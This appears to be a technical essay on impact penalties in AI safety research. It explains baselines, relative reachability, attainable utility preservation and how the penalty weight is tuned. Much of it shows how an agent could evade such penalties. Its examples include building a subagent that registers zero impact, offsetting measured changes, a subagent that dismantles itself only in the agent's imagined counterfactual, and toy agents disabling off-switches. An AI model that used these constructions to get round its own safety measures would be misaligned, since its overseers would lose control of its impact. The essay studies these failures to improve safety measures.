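# Doing nothing or releasing a subagent: what an impact penalty makes an AI agent prefer

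## What an impact penalty measures

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when it changes the world more than its task requires. AI safety researchers proposed it because a designer can usually write down the task, but not everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a very powerful system that is meant to filter spam and could do so by shutting down the internet. A designer can forbid that plan, but an impact penalty, if it worked, would also discourage plans that nobody thought to forbid.

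Subagents are one of the harder cases for an impact penalty. A subagent is a separate machine or program that the agent builds or starts and that then acts on its own. An agent that does nothing receives no penalty, so it seems the agent should build a subagent only when the extra reward exceeds the penalty for building it. Whether that penalty is a sensible size depends on how change is measured, and the main proposals measure it in quite different ways.

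### The objective

The usual toy example is a robot that has to cross a room as fast as it can, with a vase on the shortest path. If its objective includes only speed, the robot walks through the vase instead of around it. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the broken vase counts as a side effect because the robot did not need to break it to get across. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this with an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the omelette requires it, so a ban on all irreversible changes would stop the agent from making it.

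A penalty is more flexible than a ban because the agent can weigh it against the reward. The general form is

R0 − λ · D(s; s′)

Here R0 is the task reward, which the agent was built to pursue. The state s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a baseline state, another version of the world used for comparison. The deviation measure D is a number for how far s is from s′, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that most proposals in the literature fit this form.

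Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short route through the vase earns 10, the long route earns 9, and a broken vase has a deviation of 0.5. With λ = 1, the agent prefers the short route, which scores 9.5 after the penalty. With λ = 4, the short route scores only 8, so the agent prefers the long one. Now suppose that making an omelette earns 10, making none earns 0, and the broken eggs also have a deviation of 0.5. The agent cooks as long as λ is below 20. Any λ between 2 and 20 therefore gives the behaviour we want in both cases, but such a range may not exist for a real task.

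Armstrong and Levinstein add that the task reward should have an upper bound that the agent can easily get close to, while the penalty should have no bound. Otherwise, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty for a large impact.

### The baseline

Three choices of s′ recur in this literature. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, then done nothing on that step.

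A small world from Krakovna and colleagues pulls these apart. A vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. Say the vase would reach the end at step 5. The robot lifts it off at step 1, puts it on the floor and stands idle from then on. At step 6 the comparison looks like this:

| Baseline | The vase in the baseline state | What the robot pays at step 6 |
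|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Whole, on the belt | Little: the vase has only moved |
| Inaction | In pieces | The difference between a whole vase and a broken one, and the same again at every later step |
| Stepwise inaction | Whole, on the floor | Nothing |

The inaction baseline keeps penalizing the robot for having done its job. The robot can end the penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes each action only once, on the step when the agent takes it.

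Suppose instead that the robot is working elsewhere and never touches the vase, which breaks at step 5. Both inaction baselines also contain a broken vase, so the robot gets no penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, where the vase is whole, the robot is penalized for a breakage it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to interfere and stop the vase from breaking. Saving a vase may look helpful, but Krakovna also gives the example of a person about to eat a sandwich, where an agent penalized whenever options disappear has a reason to take the sandwich away.

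All of this assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, as it does in toy worlds. There the agent has a no-op, written ∅, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. They imagine the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and they take the blocked case as the baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two baselines can differ, because even an idle machine can change its surroundings by being there. They also note that idling is not always safe. If the agent is driving a car on a highway, a no-op probably means a crash, which makes it a poor standard of harmlessness.

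### Delayed effects and the inaction rollout

The stepwise baseline compares two states that differ by a single action, but many effects take more than one step to appear. If a robot puts a vase *onto* the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The vase breaks two steps after that, but by then both of the states being compared come after the robot's action, so both contain the broken vase and the penalty doesn't count the breakage.

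The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, which simulates the two states forward for some steps with the agent idle. The penalty then compares the results. The vase breaks in the run where the robot put it on the belt but stays intact in the run where the robot kept still, so the penalty counts the breakage when the robot sets the vase down.

The comparison method also determines whether the penalty captures effects on the agent itself. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. A one-step comparison gives no penalty for disabling the switch on the first step, because an agent that idles on that step can still disable it on the second, so its prospects are the same either way. If both runs continue with the agent idle after the first step,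 it shuts down only in the run where it left the switch on, and the comparison detects the difference.

Versions of the rollout differ in which time steps they compare. Turner and colleagues compare the two runs at one later step, which takes little computation but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give distant steps less weight.

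### The deviation measure

The oldest relevant measure is twenty billion questions, from a paper by Armstrong and Levinstein dated 2015 that appeared online in 2017. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in June 2018. In February 2019, Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

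**Twenty billion questions** starts from a very long list of facts about the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they think a superintelligent system would need millions or billions of them. They count two worlds as the same if every variable has the same value in both. For each possible combination of values, they compare its probability with the AI on to its probability with the AI off, and the penalty is the largest difference. Later discussions use a simpler version, the difference in the variables' expected values. In both versions, the designer has to leave out anything tied too closely to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use.

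The penalty uses probabilities so that it mostly ignores effects nobody could have predicted. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks Alice over Bob partly because the breakfast included apricots. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so the expected values hardly change. A takeover of the world's resources should change a great many of them. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that a system already in control of the world could set every variable to any value. They intend the penalty to stop the agent before it gains that control.

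**Relative reachability** is a penalty on losing options. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could get there from the baseline state with how easily it could get there from the current one. It counts only the losses and averages them over all states:

D(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. If we ignore everything else in it, a room with two vases that nobody can mend has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and both broken. From the first state, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it loses access to two of them, for a penalty of 1/2. If it breaks both, it loses access to three, for a penalty of 3/4. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent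 can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

The full version discounts by time, so reach(s, x) shrinks with each step the agent needs to get from s to x. If the agent can mend a broken vase in five steps and the discount is 0.9 per step, breaking the vase lowers the reachability of the starting state from 1 to about 0.59, so the agent is penalized even though it can repair the damage.

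**Attainable utility preservation** replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent does not pursue and which serve only to measure what it could do. For each auxiliary reward R, the value V_R(s) is the amount of R the agent could expect to collect from state s if it devoted itself to R from now on. This amount is the agent's attainable utility for R. The quantity Q_R(s, a) is the same except that it fixes the first move: the agent takes action a now and devotes itself to R afterwards. The penalty for action a in state s is

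Penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary rewards R of |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

The bars mean absolute value, so gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues describe a housekeeping agent whose task is to vacuum. It becomes worse at setting the table if it topples the table to reach the floor underneath, and better at making an omelette if it brushes against the stove and turns on a burner. AUP penalizes both changes, whereas relative reachability, as its inventors define it, would penalize only lost options. According to Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), attainable utility was meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability was meant to make sure that the agent kept enough power to reach many states.

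Turner illustrates the arithmetic with an example. An agent stands next to a bucket of red paint and a closet. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the neighbouring square, or enter the closet, which it cannot then leave. Each of four auxiliary rewards is 1 if a certain condition holds and 0 otherwise. The entries below are the Q values, the best the agent could still do on each reward after its first move.

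| Condition rewarded | After doing nothing | After painting | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The square is not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent is not in the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Penalty** (average change from doing nothing) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Painting costs the agent one option out of four, because it cannot clean the square again. Entering the closet costs two, since from inside it can neither reach the bucket nor get back out. (Turner averages over the rewards here instead of adding them up, which changes only the scale.)

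The agent's choice depends on the task reward and λ as well as the penalties. Suppose the task is to paint the square, the reward is 1, and λ is 2. Painting then scores 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, entering the closet scores 0 − 2 × 1/2 = −1, and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and then stops. In the published version, Turner and colleagues don't multiply the penalty by λ but divide it by N times an "impact unit", the penalty of some small reference action. A larger N reduces the weight of the penalty, so the agent accepts more impact for the same reward.

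None of these measures is defined in terms of human preferences, and part of their appeal was that a designer might get safety without specifying what people value. Krakovna has since said on AXRP that a useful measure probably can't be free of human values. Someone has to choose the variables, the states or the auxiliary rewards, and that choice reflects a view of which changes matter.

### Whose abilities the penalty counts

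An indexical penalty is defined by what a particular agent could do, while a non-indexical penalty is defined by what happens in the world, whoever causes it. Attainable utility is indexical because each Q value assumes that this agent, and no other, devotes itself to the auxiliary reward. Relative reachability is also indexical because it counts only journeys this agent could make. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) gives twenty billion questions as the example of a non-indexical penalty. Under that penalty, a given air pressure in Dhaka counts the same whether the agent, a subagent or nobody brought it about.

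Suppose, in the paint and closet example, that a second machine, which the agent built earlier, is next to the bucket when the agent enters the closet. If the machine obeys orders shouted through the door, the agent can still get the square painted, so its attainable utility for paint stays at 1 and the penalty for entering falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the machine takes no orders and leaves the bucket alone, the attainable utility for paint drops to 0 and the penalty is still 1/2. But if the agent gives no order, the bucket is upright, the square is clean, and the agent is in the closet in both cases, so a penalty on those visible facts is the same.

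An indexical penalty depends on whether a subagent works as an extension of the agent or independently of it, even when nothing else in the world differs. The formulas have no separate term for subagents that could correct for this. To add one, a designer would need a general test for what counts as a subagent. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one participant calls that problem unsolved and suspects it has no solution.

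## When doing nothing beats a subagent, and what tips the choice

An agent with an impact penalty carries out the plan with the highest score. Doing nothing from the start has no penalty under either inaction baseline, so if it also earns no task reward, it scores zero. The agent therefore prefers a subagent to idling only if

task reward gained by building it > λ × penalty for building it

For example, if a subagent would bring in 0.9 at a penalty of 0.5, the agent prefers building it when λ is below 1.8 and doing nothing when λ is above 1.8.

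The penalty on the right-hand side covers every step of the construction. With an inaction rollout, the penalty for switching the subagent on also includes the effects the simulation predicts. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs no further penalty after that, because it can do nothing while the subagent works. In some toy worlds, a well-designed subagent reduces even the construction penalty to zero, so no value of λ deters the agent. If the penalty is small but positive, the outcome depends on λ and on what else the agent could do.

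### The largest penalty an agent will accept

In 2018, Turner proved that if an AUP agent's task reward always lies between 0 and 1, the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty (λ times the penalty) is above 1. Penalties are sums of absolute values, so they are never negative, and a later action can't cancel an earlier penalty. Any plan that contains the action can therefore earn at most 1 and loses more than 1, so it scores below zero, whereas doing nothing scores at least zero.

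Turner illustrates the limit with an off-switch. An agent stands in the leftmost of three squares and earns its task reward in the rightmost one, but it thinks a human is 95% likely to switch it off first. It has three auxiliary rewards, one for standing in each square. It can obtain any of them if it disables the switch, but none once it is switched off. Disabling the switch therefore changes its ability to obtain them by an average of 0.95, and with λ = 2 the scaled penalty is 1.9. The agent could earn at most 1 by disabling the switch, so it doesn't disable it.

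The same limit rules out any subagent with a scaled penalty above 1, however much task reward it would bring. Turner expected powerful subagents to exceed that threshold. AUP penalizes changes regardless of who is to blame for them, so he argued that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one. An agent that can direct its successor becomes better at pursuing many auxiliary rewards, while one that can't has a powerful rival and becomes worse at pursuing them, and AUP penalizes both changes. Turner also expected most of the penalty to come at once, when the agent switches the successor on, because that action changes what the agent can expect from then on.

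The limit is a theorem, but the claim about successors rests only on an informal argument about the size of the penalty. That argument doesn't cover a subagent that helps its maker in some ways and hinders it in others, leaving the maker's abilities roughly unchanged.

Turner also proved in 2018 that if an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own task, the action also changes the attainable utility of at least one other reward. This theorem does not fill the gap, because it assumes that the auxiliary rewards include every computable reward, and a designer's short list might leave out the one that changes. Even with the full list, the theorem guarantees only that the penalty is above zero, so the penalty could be 0.001.

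A designer could also satisfy the limit in a useless way, by adding 2 to the penalty of every action except the no-op and setting λ to 1. Each of those actions then has a scaled penalty above 1, so the agent provably never builds a subagent, but it also never does anything other than the no-op.

### Adding a small useful task

Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, accepts that building a subagent can't have a lower penalty than doing nothing forever. But designers want the agent to do something, so they will set λ or the task reward at a level where it acts. At that level, building a subagent only has to score better than every safe and useful thing the agent could do instead, and Armstrong thinks this is plausible.

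In this invented example, the agent can do nothing, do a small useful task itself, or build a subagent that would earn more of the same reward. The last three columns give each option's score for three values of λ.

| Option | Reward | Penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Small task | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.1** | −0.1 |
| Subagent | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.4** | −0.1 | −1.1 |

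The agent does nothing at λ = 4, does the task at λ = 2, and builds the subagent at λ = 1. Doing nothing scores zero, so the task beats it when the task's reward of 0.3 is more than λ times its penalty of 0.1, which means λ is below 3. The subagent beats the task when its extra reward of 0.6 is more than λ times its extra penalty of 0.4, which means λ is below 1.5. The agent therefore does the task for any λ between 1.5 and 3.

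If the only alternative were doing nothing, the agent would prefer the subagent at any λ below 1.8. When the task is also available, the agent prefers the subagent only below 1.5, because the ratio of extra reward to extra penalty is lower when the subagent is compared with the task than when it is compared with doing nothing. Turner makes the same point with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays 20 dollars for one hour, and a newspaper route pays 45 dollars for four. The route pays 11.25 dollars an hour on average, but it pays only 25 dollars more than mowing for three more hours of work, or about 8.33 an hour. Someone who values an hour at 10 dollars should mow the lawn, even though the route would be better than staying at home.

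### When a safe range exists

Small changes to the numbers can remove the range of λ in which the agent does the task. Suppose the subagent's penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and nothing else changes. The subagent now beats doing nothing when λ is below 4.5, and it beats the task when λ is below 6. The agent therefore builds the subagent when λ is below 4.5, does nothing when λ is higher, and never does the task.

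The same can happen if the task becomes less rewarding. If the subagent's penalty is 0.5 again and the task's reward drops from 0.3 to 0.15, the task beats doing nothing only when λ is below 1.5. As a designer lowers λ from a high value, the agent switches from doing nothing to releasing the subagent at 1.8, and below that it always prefers the subagent to the task.

To find the general rule, call the task's reward and penalty r and p, and the subagent's r′ and p′. Assume that the subagent earns more than the task and has a higher penalty. The task beats doing nothing when λ is below r/p, and the subagent beats the task when λ is below (r′ − r)/(p′ − p). For there to be a range in which the agent does the task, the second number has to be smaller than the first:

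(r′ − r)/(p′ − p) < r/p

Multiplying out and cancelling the term that appears on both sides leaves r′p < rp′, or

r′/p′ < r/p

A safe range exists only if the task earns more reward per unit of penalty than the subagent does. (If the subagent earns more *and* has a penalty no higher than the task's, it wins at every λ low enough for the agent to act at all, so again there is no safe range.)

In the original example, the task earns 3 per unit of penalty and the subagent earns 1.8. The table below shows how the range changes with the numbers.

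| Change to the example | Task: reward per unit of penalty | Subagent: reward per unit of penalty | λ for which the agent does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Subagent's penalty falls to 0.4 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 to 3 |
| Subagent's penalty falls to 0.2 | 3 | 4.5 | None |
| Task's reward falls to 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.8 | None |
| Both penalties rise by 0.2 | 1 | 1.29 | None |

The last row shows that a higher penalty isn't always safer. Adding the same amount to both penalties triples the penalty for the task but raises the penalty for the subagent by only 40%. A fixed penalty for doing anything at all gives the agent a reason to choose the plan with the largest reward. The useless penalty described earlier, with 2 added to every action, has this fault in an extreme form. The agent is idle at λ = 1, but if a designer lowers λ to get it to act, it builds the subagent at 0.36,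 while the task would not become worthwhile until 0.14.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that any action in the real world may carry a fixed penalty of this kind. People might report and discuss the mere fact that a powerful AI had done something, and that discussion might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If so, even the most modest action has a large impact, and there may be no safe setting for the penalty, because the agent would either do nothing or do something with a large impact.

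The way the penalty is measured can also make it higher for useful work than for building a subagent. Armstrong argues in his comment that an intelligent subagent could control the auxiliary rewards much more finely than ordinary actions can, so building one might have a lower penalty than almost anything else the agent could do. A respondent agrees that this is the comparison that matters, but maintains that the penalty would still reflect any impact the subagent has in the rollouts.

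The reply also gives an example in which ordinary work is heavily penalized. An agent driving along a winding road has to keep turning the wheel. At each bend, the stepwise baseline with a rollout compares a car that takes the bend with a car that runs off the road because its driver did nothing, and the agent is penalized for the difference. If the agent builds a subagent to drive, it can then do nothing and be penalized only for building the subagent. If there are 20 bends with a penalty of 0.05 each, driving has a total penalty of 1. If building the subagent has a penalty of 0.5, the agent prefers to build it at any positive λ, even though the subagent earns no extra reward and takes the car to the same place.

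### Choosing λ

Turner starts with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, lowers it gradually until the agent does something useful, and then stops. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure and doubted that it was safe. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so nobody knows how large the steps should be. The agent might stay idle through a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

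In 2020, Turner suggested that catastrophic plans should have at least about ten times the penalty of the most impactful reasonable plan. A catastrophic plan is one the designers would consider a disaster, such as building a powerful subagent that nobody can control. A reasonable plan does the job well enough without causing a disaster.

Suppose reasonable plans earn between 0.4 and 0.7 and have penalties of at most 1, catastrophic plans have penalties of at least 10, and no plan earns more than 1. The best reasonable plan earns at least 0.3 more than any plan that earns less than 0.4, and its penalty is at most 1 higher, so it beats all those plans, including doing nothing, once λ is below 0.3. A catastrophic plan earns at most 0.3 more than the best reasonable plan, and its penalty is at least 9 higher, so it can't win until λ is below about 0.033. Between those values, the agent chooses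 a plan that is good enough and not catastrophic. The upper value is nine times the lower one, so a designer who halves λ at each step can't skip the range.

In the earlier example, the safe range for λ runs from 1.5 to 3, and larger steps could skip over it. A designer who started at λ = 4 and divided by four would see the agent do nothing at 4 and build the subagent at 1.

The designer also can't use the ratio to choose a starting λ. An agent that started at λ = 0.01 could choose a catastrophic plan immediately, even if every catastrophic plan had ten times the penalty of a reasonable one. Turner suggests starting with a λ that allows about as much impact as his small reference action, such as making one paperclip.

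As the gap between the penalties narrows, the procedure becomes less reliable and then fails. Take a single reasonable plan with reward 0.7 and penalty 1, and a subagent with reward 1:

- If the subagent's penalty is 10, the agent carries out the reasonable plan for λ between 0.033 and 0.7.
- If its penalty is 2, the range shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.7.
- If its penalty is 1.2, the range is gone. The agent does nothing until λ reaches 0.83, and then it builds the subagent.

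The factor of ten is thus a safety margin, since in this case the procedure breaks down only when the subagent's penalty drops below about 1.43. The designer gets no warning of this, because the first setting of λ at which the agent does anything is the one at which it builds the subagent. At every higher setting the agent is idle, just as it would be if the procedure were working. If the subagent's penalty were only 0.01, that first setting would be λ = 100.

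One of Turner's gridworld experiments shows how a threshold can depend on the wrong thing. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the level, which removes the agent's ability to collect any auxiliary reward and so brings a penalty of about λ. An agent trained with the original kind of AUP penalty disabled the switch and finished the level when λ was 1 or less. Nearly all of the penalty came from ending the level rather than from disabling the switch. If the level had continued after the goal, a much larger λ might have been needed to stop the agent.

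Turner also considers capping impact instead of subtracting a penalty scaled by λ from the reward. The agent then picks the plan with the highest reward among those whose penalty is below the cap. A safe cap exists whenever the task has a lower penalty than the subagent, which is a weaker condition than a safe λ requires. If the task has a reward of 0.15 and a penalty of 0.1, and the subagent has a reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5, no λ makes the agent do the task, but any cap between 0.1 and 0.5 does.

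He still prefers weighting the penalty by λ to capping it, partly because weighting takes diminishing returns into account. Suppose the task earns 0.8, still with a penalty of 0.1, and the subagent still earns 0.9 with a penalty of 0.5. The agent now does the task for any λ between 0.25 and 8, a 32-fold range, while the safe caps still run only from 0.1 to 0.5. This is a good reason to use the bounded, easily satisfied task reward that Armstrong and Levinstein recommend, because a subagent can add little if the task already earns nearly the maximum. Neither method helps if the subagent's measured penalty is lower than the task's.

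Even if there is a safe range, the designer may not stop inside it. Turner concedes that the procedure can tempt a designer whose agent is modestly useful to get greedy and seek a little more from it. He still prefers adjusting λ to using an impact measure with no such setting, where nobody would know beforehand how much impact it allowed.

### Small deviations that change the agent's choice

In the three-way example, the subagent's penalty only has to fall from 0.5 to 0.3 for the safe range to disappear. It doesn't have to reach zero, and several different effects could lower it enough.

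**Offsetting a measured change.** The agent can cancel part of the penalty by designing a subagent that helps or hinders it by about the right amount. Suppose building the subagent uses up parts and lowers the agent's attainable utility for some auxiliary reward from 0.80 to 0.72, a measured change of 0.08. If the subagent would offer help worth 0.05 whenever the agent pursued that reward, the attainable utility rises to 0.77 and the measured change falls to 0.03. Help worth 0.08 would remove the change, and help worth 0.20 would produce a change of 0.12 in the other direction. The subagent only has to get the amount roughly right for each auxiliary reward.

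Armstrong uses this idea in *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful. His agent earns a reward for reaching a button at the far end of a long corridor. Teleporters in alcoves along the corridor would make it very powerful, and the penalty keeps it always two moves from the nearest one, so it zigzags towards the button. It could also build a subagent on the spot, which can enter a teleporter and reach the button almost at once. Building the subagent incurs no penalty in this world, and the agent does so if walking would take three turns longer than building.

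When the penalty is not a factor, the choice depends on time. Suppose the reward shrinks by 10% for every turn of delay and construction takes 10 turns. The subagent then presses the button on turn 13, for a reward of about 0.25. If the walk takes 12 turns, it earns about 0.28, and the agent walks. If the walk takes 30 turns, it earns only about 0.04, and the agent builds the subagent. A comment under *Appendix* points out that the result also depends on λ, the weight given to impact relative to reward. If construction had a penalty of 0.1 and the walk had none, the agent would walk the 30 turns once λ was above about 2.1.

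**Smoothing out fluctuations.** An agent might also build a subagent to reduce the penalty on its own work. The penalty adds up the size of each change in attainable utility, so small rises and falls don't cancel. Suppose a task earns 0.3 and takes 50 steps, each of which moves the agent's attainable utility up or down by 0.004. Even if the agent finishes with the same abilities it started with, its penalties total 0.2. At λ = 2, the task scores −0.1, so the agent would rather do nothing. If it can first build a device that keeps its attainable utility steady, at a penalty of 0.05, the task scores 0.2 and the agent builds the device.

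Turner raised this possibility in 2020, in connection with a later version of AUP that penalizes only increases. He doubted that it would lead to anything dangerous, since there seem to be many ways to reduce fluctuations and it isn't clear why an all-powerful subagent would be the easiest. A simple device might work just as well. Armstrong's point about fine control suggests otherwise, because an intelligent machine could hold many auxiliary rewards steady at once, which a simple device probably couldn't. Which of them is right depends on how many rewards the penalty tracks and how precisely the agent has to control them. Even so, Turner counted the incentive to minimize fluctuations, and to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible, among the main problems remaining in this version.

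Turner thinks almost any action, even a random one, could replace the no-op as the default, unless it systematically makes the agent better at pursuing its reward. If the default does that, the agent can gain the same amount of ability by acting, without a penalty.

In a variant of the original example, both penalties come from *increases* in a single attainable utility. Building the subagent takes ten steps and adds 0.05 at each, for a total of 0.5, while the task takes one step and adds 0.1. If the no-op is replaced with a default that itself adds 0.03 per step, perhaps because the robot idles on a charging pad, each construction step is only 0.02 above the default. The subagent's penalty then falls to 0.2 and the task's to 0.07. The subagent now yields a reward of 4.5 per unit of penalty and the task about 4.3, so the safe range is gone. The new default lowers the subagent's penalty more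 because it subtracts 0.03 at every step, and construction takes more steps.

If the agent counts only future penalties, a plan becomes more attractive as it nears completion. At λ = 2.5, the subagent in the original example isn't worth starting, because it would score 0.9 − 1.25 = −0.35. But if the agent has already completed six of the ten construction steps for some other reason, such as sorting parts for its task, the remaining four steps have a penalty of only 0.2. The agent then finishes the subagent, because doing so scores 0.9 − (2.5 × 0.2) = 0.4.

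Turner noticed a simpler version of this problem in 2018. An agent expects that pressing a button will earn 0.5, with a penalty of 0.1. It would never plan to press the button more than five times, but if the button keeps failing, the agent replans after each attempt and may go on pressing indefinitely. His fix is to subtract all past penalties from any plan that involves further action, but not from a plan to do nothing from then on. With this rule, finishing the subagent scores −0.35 again, and the agent stops. But the rule counts only the agent's own past actions, so if a person had left the subagent six-tenths built, the agent would have no past penalties to subtract, and finishing it would still score 0.4.

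## Why building a subagent can register as no impact

If building a subagent incurs no penalty, raising λ makes the problem worse, because it increases the penalty on ordinary ways of doing the task and leaves the subagent unpenalized. Armstrong showed that this can happen under the stepwise inaction baseline in a small gridworld, then argued that it holds much more widely. The wider claim depends on what happens while the subagent is only partly built, and on whether the penalty includes an inaction rollout.

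### The teleporter world

In the corridor world of *Appendix*, the robot can move one square in any direction on each turn, including diagonally, or do nothing. It can handle objects in the eight squares around it. An alcove opens off the top of the corridor every three squares. Each alcove has a glowing square, set back alternately by one square or two. Once the robot reaches a glowing square, it can teleport anywhere from then on. The robot gets a task reward R0 of 1 for pressing a blue button far along the corridor.

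The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward R, which is worth Ω if the robot ever stands on a red button. No path leads to the button, so the robot has to reach a teleporter first. If the nearest teleporter is k turns away, reaching the button takes k+1 turns, including one to teleport. With a discount factor of γ per turn, the robot's attainable utility for R is therefore Ωγ^(k+1).

A step towards the teleporter raises this to Ωγ^k, whereas idling would have left it at Ωγ^(k+1). The penalty for the step is the difference:

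Ω(γ^k − γ^(k+1))

A step away has a penalty of Ω(γ^(k+1) − γ^(k+2)), by the same reasoning. The robot starts at k = 2. With γ = 0.9 and Ω = 100, its attainable utility there is 72.9. A step closer raises that to 81, for a penalty of 8.1, and a step away lowers it to 65.61, for a penalty of 7.29.

These penalties are large enough to restrain a robot working alone. Walking all the way to the teleporter incurs penalties of 8.1 and then 9, or 17.1 in total, while the reward for the task is never more than 1. At any λ above about 0.06, the robot stays away from the teleporters. It can still do its job by zigzagging, but only because of how Armstrong arranged the alcoves. If the only teleporters were at the two ends, the robot would have to walk away from one of them, and with a large enough Ω it would never set out.

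If the parts for a subagent are within reach, the first robot assembles it in a neighbouring square, switches it on and then idles while the subagent teleports to the blue button.

| What happens on the step | Attainable utility for R afterwards | The same if the agent had idled | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves towards a teleporter | 81 | 72.9 | 8.1 |
| The agent moves away from a teleporter | 65.61 | 72.9 | 7.29 |
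| The agent adds a part to the subagent | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
| The agent switches the subagent on | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |
| The agent idles while the subagent reaches a teleporter | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 |

The attainable utility stays at 72.9 because the agent never moves, and its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter. The subagent has the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent, but the penalty measures only how soon the agent itself could reach the red button.

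The plan works because R0 gives a reward when any robot is on the blue button. Armstrong adds that if the first robot itself had to be on the button, the subagent could suitably cripple it and then carry it there.

### The penalty once the agent is idle

The zeros in the table have two different causes. While the agent is building the subagent, the penalty is zero because of where the agent stands and how it designs the subagent. Once the agent is idle, the penalty is zero because of the baseline, regardless of the design.

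If the agent did nothing on its last step, the stepwise baseline state s′ is simply the current state s, and any sensible deviation measure gives D(s; s) = 0. In the AUP formula, the two terms are the same number:

|Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, ∅)| = 0

This holds for every auxiliary reward, and the same collapse happens with relative reachability and twenty billion questions. The subagent could take over the corridor or dismantle its maker, and both of the compared states would include the result. The only thing it must not do is force the agent to act. (In a world with randomness, two simulated next states can differ even if the agent idles in both, so a measure that compares particular outcomes would pick up some noise. Q values are averages over outcomes, so the AUP penalty is still exactly zero.)

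Under some versions of the penalty, the agent doesn't have to stay idle. If only increases in attainable utility count, the subagent can dismantle the agent, with the agent's help, without penalty, because dismantling only removes abilities. If decreases also count, the subagent can first promise to deliver the red button's reward two turns after the agent asks for it. Asking takes one turn, so the reward would arrive after three turns, just as it would if the agent walked to a teleporter, and the attainable utility stays at 72.9. The subagent can then dismantle the agent without the agent ever asking for the reward.

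### Leaving attainable utility unchanged

The corridor is a special case because the subagent happens to be of no use to the agent in reaching the red button. Armstrong's *In theory* (2020) gives a construction that doesn't depend on the layout.

Building a subagent can register as no impact because Q_R assumes the agent will devote itself to R, which the agent does not plan to do. If the subagent can tell whether the agent has done so, it can behave one way in the imagined case, which determines the penalty, and another way in the actual case.

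Armstrong first supposes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action, so as to separate the effect of having a subagent from the effects of making one. He then makes four assumptions:

1. The agent can let the subagent see which policy it is following.
2. The subagent can take itself apart.
3. The subagent has an ordinary policy that would yield no more of any auxiliary reward than the agent could get by pursuing that reward outright.
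4. The subagent has to obey a special rule only on the turn after the agent builds it.

The subagent takes itself apart if the agent switches to the best policy for some auxiliary reward R, and otherwise follows its ordinary policy.

To calculate Q_R for building the subagent, we assume the agent builds it and then pursues only R. The subagent sees this and dismantles itself, which leaves the agent where it would have been after idling for a turn. So Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅) for every R, and the penalty is zero. In reality, the agent idles after building the subagent, which sees this and operates without restrictions from the next turn on.

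The third assumption is needed because Q_R uses the agent's *best* policy for R. If the subagent's ordinary work would produce more of R than the agent could collect by pursuing R directly, the agent's best way to get R would be to let the subagent work. Q_R would then rise, and the agent would be penalized for the increase. Armstrong thinks it is easy to find policies that satisfy this assumption, but harder to find one that also earns a lot of task reward.

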